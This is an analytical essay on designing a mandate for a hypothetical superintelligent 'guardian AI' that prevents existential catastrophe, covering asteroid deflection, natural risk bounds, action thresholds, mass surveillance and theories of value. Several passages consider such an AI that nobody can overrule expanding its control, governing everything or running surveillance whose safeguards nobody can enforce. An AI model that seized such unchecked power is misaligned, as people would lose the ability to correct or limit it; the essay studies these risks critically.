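Sagan and Ostro were more worried about deflection technology than about asteroids, because anyone who can turn an asteroid away from the Earth can also turn a harmless one towards it. Aiming one at the Earth is harder, but they thought it would not take vastly more effort. They calculated that about 60 megatons of nuclear explosives could make one known asteroid, 1991 OA, hit the Earth in 2070. They knew of no other way in which a small number of nuclear weapons could destroy global civilisation.

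Finding asteroids also makes it easier to aim one at the Earth. Astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids as large as 1 km in 1994, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one a century would pass close enough for someone to redirect it at the Earth. Astronomers now know of 874, so by the same estimate one would pass close enough about every eleven years.

Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over* recounts how Sagan illustrated the problem with Camarina, an ancient Sicilian city. Its people drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had been protecting the city, and their enemies then destroyed them. Sagan and Ostro advised surveying the sky at once but not developing deflection until someone found an asteroid on course to hit Earth. The warning would probably come decades ahead, so people would lose almost nothing by waiting.

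Asteroid surveys have strengthened the argument that ready-made deflection technology could do more harm than good. Its proponents estimated in 1994 that the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century was one in a few thousand. If the remaining danger is closer to 1 in 110,000, the technology would do more harm than good even if the chance of its misuse causing such a disaster were only 1 in 100,000 per century.

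Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* takes the opposite view, although it accepts that the technology could in principle be used as a weapon. There are good reasons not to worry about asteroid weapons in ordinary wars. A missile arrives within an hour, while an aimed asteroid might take years, and other countries might see it coming and deflect it. An asteroid big enough to destroy civilisation would also kill the attackers. That would not deter someone who wanted to kill everyone. Sagan and Ostro had such people in mind, and pointed out that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive.

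A guardian AI would largely remove the dilemma, because it could deflect an asteroid someone had aimed at Earth just as it would a natural one. It could let people practise deflection while it inspected each mission, which would be easy because the missions would be few and in open space. People would have to trust the AI with the same weapon, but if they had already accepted a superintelligence that can defeat every army, letting it move asteroids would add little risk.

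### What the potential reading adds

The potential-based definition hardly changes the minimum size of natural asteroid that the AI has to stop. An impact too small to bring down civilisation would rarely deprive humanity of most of its future, unless perhaps a government used the emergency to make itself permanent.

The choice of definition matters more when people can aim asteroids. A ruler who alone could do this could threaten to destroy other countries' capitals one at a time with asteroids a few hundred metres wide. If the other countries surrendered, nobody would die. Under the extinction and collapse readings, a guardian AI would have no reason to interfere, since each asteroid is below its threshold and none was needed. Under the potential reading, it would have to stop the ruler from using the threat to establish a permanent world dictatorship.

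The AI would therefore need to know who controlled every spacecraft that could move an asteroid, including those of mining companies that wanted to bring one closer to the Earth. It could keep the technology to itself, share it among several countries, or promise to deflect any asteroid that someone aimed at the Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought that distributing the technology among many nations, or confining it to the United Nations, was wildly unrealistic under the politics of 1994. A promise from a guardian AI would be simpler and would leave people free to use asteroids peacefully. But the AI would have to protect single cities, which the other two definitions do not require.

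### Whether people should go first

People can find most large asteroids and have begun learning to move them, so the AI could limit itself to cases where their defences fall short. It would tell governments what it had found and let them try to deflect the asteroid. It would step in only when waiting longer would make its own deflection unreliable.

This would help people maintain their skills in case the guardian AI failed. It would also let them make choices that affect some countries more than others. A push that is too weak could move the point of impact from one country to another, and the governments concerned might reasonably want a say in who takes that risk.

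The AI has less reason to hold back with asteroids than with almost any other threat. Leaving people alone is valuable because they have their own plans, and that reason doesn't apply to an asteroid. If the AI could move a 5 km asteroid reliably and nobody objected, it would be hard to justify exposing everyone to the risk of a failed human attempt for the sake of practice. People can practise on smaller asteroids like Dimorphos. For large ones, the best rule may be to let people go first if they want to, with the AI setting a deadline well before the last possible moment.

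Letting people act first would achieve little against long-period comets, which arrive from far beyond the outermost planet. According to Sagan and Ostro, comets may make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard. A long-period comet moves faster than an asteroid, a cloud of gas and dust hides its solid core, and astronomers might have only a few months' warning. With three months left, the push needed is already close to the limit at which Sagan and Ostro expected an asteroid to break apart. They thought civilisation probably could not afford an adequate defence. A guardian AI could gain time by placing detectors far from the Sun, and these would not intrude on anyone.

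### Supervolcanoes and natural pandemics

The readings differ more over supervolcanoes. Bostrom left them off his list of extinction threats because he thought them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. People also survived the enormous eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. An AI following the extinction reading could probably ignore all but the largest eruptions. But ash and sulphur in the upper atmosphere could ruin harvests for years, so an AI following the collapse reading would have to take them seriously.

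Nobody knows how to stop such an eruption, and an AI that tried might have to drill into a volcano that people live on. Storing enough food to guarantee recovery would be safer and would also help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact.

A natural pandemic is a more familiar threat, though also unlikely to cause extinction. Bostrom nevertheless asked what would have happened if AIDS had been as contagious as the common cold, and pointed out that travel, the food trade and crowded cities help a new disease spread. A guardian AI already looking for engineered plagues would need little extra surveillance to notice natural ones.

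Stopping a natural threat could still restrict people a great deal. In a natural pandemic with no vaccine ready, for example, the AI might have to close borders or keep people at home, even though nobody had done anything wrong.

### How often nature would end humanity

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the danger from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They reasoned that if the danger were high, humanity would probably not have lasted this long. With a constant annual risk *r*, the chance of surviving for *T* years is approximately

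e<sup>−rT</sup>

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about 10 per cent, so the risk is probably below that too. If the whole genus *Homo* counts, the record is about ten times longer, and the annual risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. Rodriguez used the last figure in her estimates of recovery.

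The risk of human extinction from natural hazards is at most about 1 in 8,700 per century. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics in the coming century as high as 1 in 30, which is about 290 times that bound. Under the extinction definition, nearly all of a guardian AI's work would therefore address threats from people and their machines. The bound does not cover hazards that our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war.

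The obvious objection is survivorship bias. Any species that can study its own record has survived, however dangerous its past was, so our survival might have been luck.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall concluded that this bias was unlikely to affect their bounds. If natural extinction were common, observers would be more likely to live early in their species' history than 200,000 years into it. This argument is weaker if a species needs about that long to develop science, because then nobody could ask the question earlier. But the bounds also agree with evidence from other species, including how long mammals and our extinct relatives typically lasted. People could have learned about those extinctions whether they came early or late, so the bias affects this evidence much less.

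The same method sets a much weaker limit on the risk of collapse, because for most of those 200,000 years there was no civilisation to lose. People have farmed for only about 10,000 years, and no natural disaster has permanently ended farming everywhere in that time. By the 10 per cent standard, this shows only that the annual risk is probably below about 1 in 4,300, or roughly 2 per cent per century. The real risk is probably much lower, since astronomers can estimate the impact rate directly and most collapses would probably not be permanent. But a guardian AI that followed the collapse reading could not dismiss natural hazards simply because humanity has survived them so far.

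### Disasters that no AI could prevent

Some natural disasters might be impossible to stop. Physicists have speculated that the vacuum of space is not in its most stable state. If part of it dropped to a lower energy, a bubble of the new vacuum would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. Because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as any light from it, there could be no warning.

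Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) uses what it calls universal inevitable threats to criticise Bostrom's claim that a singleton can prevent any threat to its existence. A threat is inevitable for an agency if the agency may be able to delay it but will eventually be eliminated whatever it does, and universal if it is inevitable for every possible agency. The post's examples include the heat death of the universe, after which nothing can process information, and natural vacuum decay.

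The objection holds against a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, though vacuum decay may be a poor example. Because the universe is expanding, even light can't reach distant galaxies, so a single bubble of vacuum decay could never destroy colonies in all of them. An AI told to prevent extinction whatever the consequences might therefore have a reason to send people to distant galaxies, whether or not they wanted to go.

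By the post's definition, no agency can cause a universal inevitable threat, since the agency could have avoided the disaster by acting differently. Vacuum decay that people set off would therefore be a different kind of threat. Bostrom mentions speculation that a particle accelerator experiment might trigger it. The best current theories suggest this is impossible, and cosmic rays already collide with far more energy than present accelerators produce. If these reasons for confidence did not apply to a future experiment, a guardian AI could forbid it.

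A mandate should therefore require the AI to reduce the chance of existential catastrophe as far as its permitted powers allow, rather than to prevent every such catastrophe. Otherwise the AI might treat any remaining risk as a reason to take more resources and control, even though no amount of either could eliminate it.

### Whether a threat needs an author

The word "threat" could mean only what people or other agents do, or anything dangerous. The three definitions do not settle this, because they define existential catastrophe by its outcome and not by its cause. Whoever writes the mandate has to decide separately whether an asteroid counts as a threat.

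The argument for including only human acts is that a guardian AI resembles a police force, which stops people from harming one another but does not manage natural hazards. An AI in charge of all natural dangers might drill into volcanoes or redesign ecosystems. Leaving out natural hazards would probably add little risk this century, because the risk of natural extinction is at most about 1 in 8,700 and people may soon be able to deflect most large asteroids themselves.

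Over longer periods the loss could be enormous. At an annual risk of 1 in 870,000, the chance of natural extinction within a million years is about 68 per cent. An advanced civilisation would probably have reduced the risk long before then, but foragers living after a collapse could not. The AI would have to let an asteroid kill them all, even though it could save them by deflecting the asteroid slightly.

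The restriction would also be hard to apply. In the first days of an outbreak, nobody may know whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and the AI might have to investigate before it had the authority to stop the disease. A mining company could accidentally send an asteroid towards the Earth. If a government knew that a natural asteroid was coming and forbade anyone to deflect it, the AI would have to decide whether that made the disaster human-caused.

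Leaving out natural hazards would not make people much freer either, because telescopes and asteroid deflection interfere with hardly anyone. The AI would still have its most intrusive duties, which are watching laboratories and governments for plagues and hidden loyalties.

The mandate should therefore cover catastrophes of any cause, and separately limit what the AI may do to people to prevent them. The AI could then deflect a comet even though nobody is to blame for it, but it would need as strong a justification to confine people during a natural pandemic as during an engineered one.

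## How likely and how close a threat must be before the AI acts

A mandate that covers catastrophes of every cause still needs a trigger, a threshold for how probable and how close a threat must be before the AI may step in. The trigger can affect people's lives as much as the definition of existential catastrophe does.

A guardian AI that follows the extinction reading and acts on anything with at least a one in a million chance of ending humanity this century might close virology laboratories, restrict the sale of fast computers and forbid two nuclear powers to dispute a border. A second AI that follows the potential reading has many more outcomes to prevent. But if it acts only when a catastrophe is more likely than not to happen within a year, it might do nothing for decades, until a coup came close to making a world dictatorship permanent. Most people would probably find the first AI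 much harder to live with, although its definition is narrower.

### When a possibility becomes a threat

In 2002 Bostrom set a very low bar for existential risk. In his view, some subjective probability of disaster is enough, since people have to base their decisions on what they know. He therefore counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk. Some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and although this was physically impossible, people at the time could not rule it out.

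This is a sensible way to use the word "risk", but it would be a poor rule for deciding when an AI should act. A guardian AI might have known enough physics to dismiss the fear about the atmosphere, but it could not reduce every such probability to zero. If any nonzero probability were enough for it to act, it would have to forbid most new experiments.

Bostrom requires a much higher probability of catastrophe before anyone uses force. His case for a pre-emptive strike on a country that refuses to regulate self-replicating machines assumes that doing nothing would very probably lead to existential catastrophe, though the danger need not be close. He argues that going ahead without regulation is already an act of aggression, because it endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. He says force should reduce the threat to an acceptable level but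 gives no figure for that level.

### How small yearly risks add up

The acceptable level of risk depends on how far ahead the AI looks. The table shows how a constant yearly risk of extinction accumulates over time.

| Risk each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

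In the first row, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 over one year but almost 1 in 10 over a century, so an AI that looked only one year ahead might reasonably leave people alone. The mandate therefore has to state a period as well as a probability. A longer period makes the AI stricter, and over an unlimited period no constant risk is acceptable, however small. A century might be a fair compromise if people could review the trigger before it ended.

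### Why stopping one person may mean watching everyone

If even a few people could do enormous damage, a strict AI would have to watch a great many. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers whether technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at working together. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, which is far short of extinction. He set the threshold there because even a disaster of that size might justify drastic measures.

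In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Few people would want to, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even if they suffered greatly for it. Punishment would not deter them, and nobody could remove the materials from circulation, so a state would have to watch all its citizens closely enough to catch anyone who started building a bomb. If the authorities watched 99 per cent of the world's people, they would miss about 80 million, and at one in a million, about 80 of those would be potential attackers.

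Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and the argument is weaker for a guardian AI that only has to prevent extinction. Homemade nuclear bombs could devastate civilisation but would probably leave survivors, so the AI would not have to stop such attacks. It would have to watch everyone only if a few people could kill all of humanity, perhaps with an engineered pathogen, using materials and equipment available almost anywhere. If the work required special equipment, the AI could watch that equipment instead. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that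 nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann are less hopeful in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They think preventing biological attacks would take as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state carries out, because a handful of people could prepare an attack in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a guardian AI screens 10 million people for signs of planning a massacre, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of those who are not planning one. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people. If one person in a million is a plotter and the AI catches them all, it will also flag 10 plotters. Each flagged person then has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being guilty, even though the test is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

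Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the example the ratio is a thousand to one, so even that policy would not justify jailing everyone the test flags. The AI would have to cut its false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent to bring the ratio down to a hundred to one.

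A second check would help. If it had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, only about 10 innocent people would remain alongside the 10 plotters. But they probably wouldn't be independent. A vaccine researcher who looked suspicious the first time because she grew dangerous viruses would look suspicious the second time for the same reason.

False alarms also matter less when the response is mild. Bostrom notes that the authorities could keep people they only weakly suspect away from dangerous equipment and materials instead of jailing them. Losing a week's work while the AI investigated further might inconvenience the researcher, but it would hardly be unjust.

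### From threats to their causes

A low threshold for action also gives the AI a reason to address the causes of threats. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* follows Ord in defining a risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it. A great-power war is a risk factor even if it kills only a small part of humanity, because it could leave countries less willing to cooperate against other dangers and more eager to build new weapons.

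In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord estimated that ruling out great-power war for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He put the total at 1 in 6, so war's share would be about 1 in 60. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance that war will *directly* cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.05 to 2 per cent. Both figures are rough guesses, but either would bring war under a mandate with a low probability threshold.

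Climate change shows how much broader a mandate could become if it covered risk factors as well as direct threats. Ord put its direct existential risk at about 1 in 1,000 over the century, and its effect on other risks at 0.1 to 1 per cent, up to ten times as much. An AI that could otherwise ignore coal-fired power stations might then have to close them.

Ord also suggested that better education could be a security factor. One could similarly argue that poverty is a risk factor, since a poor country may fail to notice an outbreak until the disease has spread abroad. The AI would then have reasons to supervise schools, pay for clinics, and investigate the causes of bad schools and poverty. Ord warned that almost everything bears on the largest risk factors, and he worried that people trying to reduce existential risk would spread their efforts too thinly. A superintelligence might have the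 resources to pursue every cause at once, so the greater danger would be that it ended up governing everything.

A probability threshold puts some limit on how remote a cause the AI may act on, because long chains of causes are usually unlikely. Ord pointed out that two independent events, each with a 1 in 100 chance, have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. Suppose each step back to a more remote cause makes catastrophe ten times less likely to follow. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would let the AI go back three steps, while a threshold of 1 in a million would let it go back six. But a threshold would not exclude broad conditions such as war or bad schooling, which affect so many people that their total effect could be large. The mandate should therefore state separately whether the AI may act on such conditions.

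### What each limit would let through

One possible limit is to forbid the AI from acting until somebody takes the last step towards a catastrophe, such as releasing a pathogen. This would stop it from interfering with schools, budgets and most research. The rule fails when the last step comes too late for the AI to prevent the catastrophe. A rival superintelligence might be unstoppable by the time it attacked, and a regime might control every army by the time it abolished elections. The rule also fails for catastrophes that have no last step, such as the slow erosion of values.

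An AI that waits until the last moment to act also has to watch more closely, because it must know exactly when that moment comes. An AI that could shut a dangerous laboratory early would not need to follow everyone who worked there. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for AI systems, in which "policing agents" monitor other AIs and intervene when their behaviour crosses a preset threshold. It warns that harmful behaviour is hard to define when so many AI systems are opaque.

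A minimum probability, such as 1 in 1,000 a year for each threat, would keep the AI from acting on far-fetched fears, but it would also let through small threats that are dangerous in combination. A hundred independent threats, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of ending humanity in any year, would all fall below the minimum. Together they would leave humanity only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. The mandate could apply the minimum to the total instead, but once the total passed it, the AI could act against even the least likely threat. People would also have to trust the AI's figures, because human estimates, such as those for engineered pathogens, differ too widely to be much use for checking them.

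Proportionality means weighing the harm that an intervention does against the danger it removes. Bostrom's rule that force should be no greater than necessary is weaker, because it permits any measure, however harsh, when nothing gentler would work. Under proportionality, the AI would have to accept some dangers because removing them would do too much harm.

How much this restrains the AI depends on whose lives it counts. If it counted the 10<sup>30</sup> future lives that Bostrom's figures suggest, removing one chance in a billion billion of extinction would be worth as much as saving a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the present population. The AI could then justify almost any action. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that a prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this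 requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on this argument, and argue that preventing catastrophes can be justified without it.

A guardian AI could justify a good deal of inspection even if it counted only people already alive. Cutting the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would prevent about 7 million expected deaths a year among them. But such an AI would let through threats that were very unlikely and very disruptive to stop. For example, it would not close every biology laboratory in the world to prevent a one in a billion chance of extinction, which amounts to eight expected deaths.

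Finally, the mandate could ban certain means, such as torture, killing, rigging elections or altering people's minds. In 2002 Bostrom proposed maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster, but only as a rule of thumb, because there are other moral aims. A ban would make some of those aims binding on the AI. The AI then could not stop a threat if doing so required banned means, for example if killing a man were the only way to keep him from opening a vial of a deadly pathogen. A superintelligence would seldom have so few options, so a ban on killing might reduce safety only a little. A ban on monitoring private homes would reduce it much more, because plotters would know where they could work unobserved.

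Unlike the other limits, a ban does not depend on a forecast, so the AI cannot weaken it by miscalculating a probability. But the ban must not have an exception for preventing existential catastrophes, since everything the AI does is for that purpose.

The best arrangement would probably combine these limits and set a different trigger for each kind of action. A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe might be enough for the AI to inspect a machine, and 1 in 1,000 for it to delay a delivery of materials, but it would need to be nearly certain before it locked anyone up. It could warn people about war or bad schools but do no more. Some slow and indirect threats would still get through. To stop those, people would have to accept an AI that acted early, on weak evidence, against people who had done nothing wrong.

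### The objection from privacy

Even an AI that hardly ever acted might watch people all the time, and many would object to that alone. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has sharply reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and how surveillance discourages free speech. Bostrom acknowledges that people who thought everything they did was recorded might become bland and conventional. He also accepts that a despot or an intolerant majority could turn a surveillance system against anyone who was different, and that building one would risk "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intended to use it that way. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that if a regime built on AI surveillance became stable, that would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. An AI following the potential reading could therefore create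 one of the dangers it is meant to prevent.

The strongest reply is that an AI can watch people without any person seeing what it finds. Peterson and colleagues compare three kinds of monitoring. Traditional surveillance, in which authorities watch citizens, tends to lead to abuse. If citizens can watch the authorities in return, they can limit abuse, but nobody has any privacy. An automatic network could avoid both problems by revealing nothing to humans unless someone sets off a tripwire agreed on beforehand. An early example was ThinThread, a US National Security Agency system that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link them to a serious crime.

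Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He is surprised by how little companies such as Apple seem to have harmed individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. He offers no design, but he thinks outside oversight and dividing the work among bodies with different motives could prevent many of the worst abuses.

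This answers much of the objection, because most of the harm from surveillance comes from what people do with the information. But the safeguards last only as long as whoever runs the system keeps them. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked the protections. A guardian AI would run its own system, and nobody could force it to keep the safeguards. Whenever it intervened, people could at least check whether someone had set off an agreed tripwire. People who believe constant surveillance is wrong in itself would still object.

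Tripwires are also easier to write for some definitions than for others. If existential catastrophe means extinction, most tripwires could describe physical acts, such as making a virus with certain properties. A tripwire for a permanent world dictatorship would have to depend on private political talk, and the AI would often have to uncover people's plans to find out whether they were dangerous.

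## Whether the line can be drawn without deciding what a good future is

Tripwires for extinction can describe physical acts, but an AI could recognise a permanent and drastic loss of potential only if it had some view of what makes a future good. An AI could therefore apply the extinction reading mostly without a theory of value, though the choice of that reading depends much more on one.

### Definitions that depend on what is desirable

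In 2002 Bostrom named "shrieks" as one class of existential risk, meaning futures that contain only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He acknowledged that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable, but he thought that some, such as a repressive world regime, would count "under most reasonable interpretations".

One of Bostrom's examples shows how much can depend on what counts as a desirable future. Many people want very much not to die, so a desirable future might be one that as many people alive today as possible live to see. If they could live on only in a posthuman world, a smooth and peaceful transition eighty years from now would come too late for nearly all of them. On this view, the delay alone would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom left open whether the view is right.

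In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that each year of delay in settling space means an enormous number of happy lives are never lived. He concluded that standard utilitarians, who count everyone who will ever live, should still put safety before speed, because it matters most that settlement eventually happens.

Two guardian AIs could have the same mandate, to protect humanity's potential for desirable development, and still disagree about whether to delay the transition. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that the transition would save everyone then alive from dying of old age. About 60 million people die each year, so some 600 million would die during the wait. The lower risk would save only 80 million of the people now alive, on average. An AI that counted only people now alive would refuse to wait. An AI that also counted future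 people would wait if the future could last a million years, because cutting the risk by one percentage point would then save 10,000 years on average, a thousand times the length of the delay.

### What a factual definition achieves

Greaves reports two advantages that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have suggested for a purely descriptive definition. Scientists often avoid evaluative language, so they might discuss existential risk more readily if its definition contained none. A descriptive definition also lets people with different values agree on which events are existential catastrophes, even if they disagree about how bad those events would be. Under an evaluative definition, they can agree that any existential catastrophe would be terrible but still disagree about which events qualify.

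People can disagree about how bad extinction would be or about which events count as existential catastrophes. Greaves doesn't think either kind of disagreement is clearly better for discussion, but the first is better for a guardian AI. People can argue about it before they build the AI, and reject the mandate if they are not persuaded. If they disagree about which events count, the AI will have to decide for itself, perhaps decades later and in the middle of a crisis.

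A mandate can also be more descriptive without covering only extinction. Greaves describes a general method of replacing evaluative wording with factual wording that one believes picks out the important cases. For example, instead of forbidding any drastic loss of potential, a mandate could forbid any group from controlling all the world's armies if nobody could remove that group. To apply this rule, the AI would need facts about armies but no theory of the good life. But Greaves points out that whoever makes the substitution relies on their own values and beliefs about the world, and that someone with different ones may think the new wording misses the point. Whoever writes the mandate would therefore still have to decide what a good future is.

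### Three theories of value on extinction

Even the judgement that extinction is very bad depends on a theory of value. Under the extinction reading, a war that killed half of all people would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity then recovered completely. Universal infertility would be one, even if everyone alive lived out a normal life, because humanity would end when the last of them died.

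On the total view, too, the second is far worse. This view takes the value of an outcome to be the sum of the well-being in every life ever lived, so the loss of all future generations outweighs four billion early deaths.

Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People who are never born lose nothing, so on a simple version the war is worse. Infertility would still harm the last generation, who would lose the chance of children and might see little point in much of their work. Person-affecting views come in many versions, and Greaves says only that it is less clear what they imply about extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

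The war would also be worse on views that prioritize preventing suffering, and some of those views imply that painless extinction would be good. Other theories imply that extinction is bad without adding up well-being, for instance because they hold that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake.

These views overlap most on violent extinction, which kills everyone now alive. People who accept quite different theories could therefore support a mandate against killing everyone. Fewer of them would support a mandate against every premature end to humanity, although it is equally factual.

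### How much loss is "drastic"

Once a definition includes losses other than extinction, it has to specify how large they must be. Cremer and Kemp complain that the usual definitions do not specify how severe the destruction of potential has to be, or how likely it must be to last. The fraction α in Greaves's formula expresses the required severity as a number, but the AI would still need a way to measure the loss.

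Suppose that a treaty permanently makes all digital minds the property of whoever creates them. Someone certain that computers cannot feel anything would see no loss. Someone who expects most future minds to be digital, and to suffer as slaves, might think the treaty destroys nearly everything worth having. These two people could agree that α should be 50 per cent and still disagree about the treaty. The word "drastic" hides such disagreement, because people can all oppose drastic losses while having different losses in mind.

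In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi ask why a loss has to be drastic. If a permanent loss of 90 per cent matters because it affects the whole future, a permanent loss of 5 per cent matters for the same reason. Some events that would not count as existential catastrophes could therefore matter more than a small change in the risk of one.

### Very good futures and nearly worthless ones

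They argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A guardian AI's mandate is close to this rule. It divides futures into catastrophes and everything else, and gives the AI no reason to prefer one acceptable future to another. This is deliberate, because people are supposed to make those choices themselves.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had already objected that Bostrom's reasoning supports improving humanity's long-term prospects in general and does not single out existential risk. Bostrom replied that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, there is little to gain by making an acceptable future slightly better. They consider three arguments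 for it:

- **Convergence.** Any civilisation that is good enough might eventually find its way to a nearly ideal state. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to any argument that might change his mind.
- **A ceiling on value.** A hundred billion free and happy people might already be close to the best possible outcome, so that most surviving civilisations would come near the limit. But suffering seems to have no matching limit. There are about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, and a future that filled them with misery could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the ideal is good. Even a tiny chance of that would make survival bad on average, so this argument for Maxipok could end up recommending extinction.
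- **The superiority of the best.** The best use of matter and energy might be so much better than any other likely use that a future without it would be almost worthless. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But the strength of a sensation such as brightness rises much more slowly than the stimulus that causes it. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

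They add two objections that apply even if one of these arguments is partly right. First, different groups may divide up the future. If those who use resources in the best way hold 30 per cent of the stars, the future could have about 30 per cent of its potential value, which is neither very good nor nearly worthless. Second, people should be unsure whether Dichotomy is true, and averaging forecasts clustered at the two extremes with evenly spread ones will usually put some probability in the middle.

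MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, so they reject another possible defence of Maxipok, that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. If those effects always faded, permanent dictatorships would be impossible and a guardian AI would need only the extinction reading. It might not even have to protect humans from a takeover by AI, since the AI that took over could continue the civilisation humans began.

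### The price of a strong world government

To compare the two ways of improving the future, *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the benefit of an action into two parts:

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The action is x, and b is a baseline in which the person does nothing useful. The first part is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

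MacAskill and Assadi apply this distinction to a choice about world government. In their example, small terrorist groups can kill everyone with biological weapons, and there is a 1 per cent risk that one will do so this century. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase control over citizens, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

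Let the future be worth 100 if humanity survives without the world government, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. Without the government, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, so the expected value is 99. With it, humanity is certain to survive, but the future is worth only 95. Forming the government has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5, so it lowers the expected value by 4.

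The government is still preferable under all three readings, because it prevents extinction, which every reading covers, and does not cause a collapse. Even under the potential reading, a 5 per cent loss is far from drastic. A guardian AI with no better way to stop the terrorists would therefore have a reason to help set up the government. By expected value, however, the government makes up for that loss only if it removes at least a 5 per cent risk of extinction.

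The potential reading limits what the AI may support, but the limit is very high. In the table, the risk stays at 1 per cent and the permanent loss varies.

| Permanent loss | Expected value with the government | Better than 99? | What the AI does under the potential reading, with α at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5 | Yes | Supports the government |
| 5% | 95 | No | Supports the government |
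| 40% | 60 | No | Supports the government |
| 60% | 40 | No | Prevents the government |

The result also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century for six centuries, humanity would have about a 94 per cent chance of surviving them. The government would then be slightly better than no government, provided nearly all the value of the future lay beyond those centuries.

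The 5 per cent is a value judgement too. Someone who cared little for diversity might put the loss at zero and welcome the government, while a committed libertarian might put it at 60 per cent and call the government a catastrophe. Calculating what follows from each figure does not show which one is right.

Lowering α would not be a good remedy. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. An AI that had to prevent every permanent loss of that size would have to supervise many of the world's treaties. It would be simpler to forbid the AI to support permanent measures when temporary ones would do. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should lapse unless people renew them. If the world government had to dissolve once the world had good defences against biological weapons, its harms would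 last for decades rather than for the rest of history. The AI could follow that rule without quantifying the value of diversity.

### How far the defences of Maxipok help

Some readers of the paper have replied that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes no sense to call it false. They argue that it should be judged by whether people who follow it choose better than people who follow some other simple rule, and that finding one case in which it fails does not supply a better rule. This is a fair defence of Bostrom's advice, since he called Maxipok a rule of thumb himself. It is a weaker defence of using Maxipok as a guardian AI's mandate, because a person can drop a rule of thumb when it gives an absurd result, but people would want an AI that nobody can overrule to keep to its mandate.

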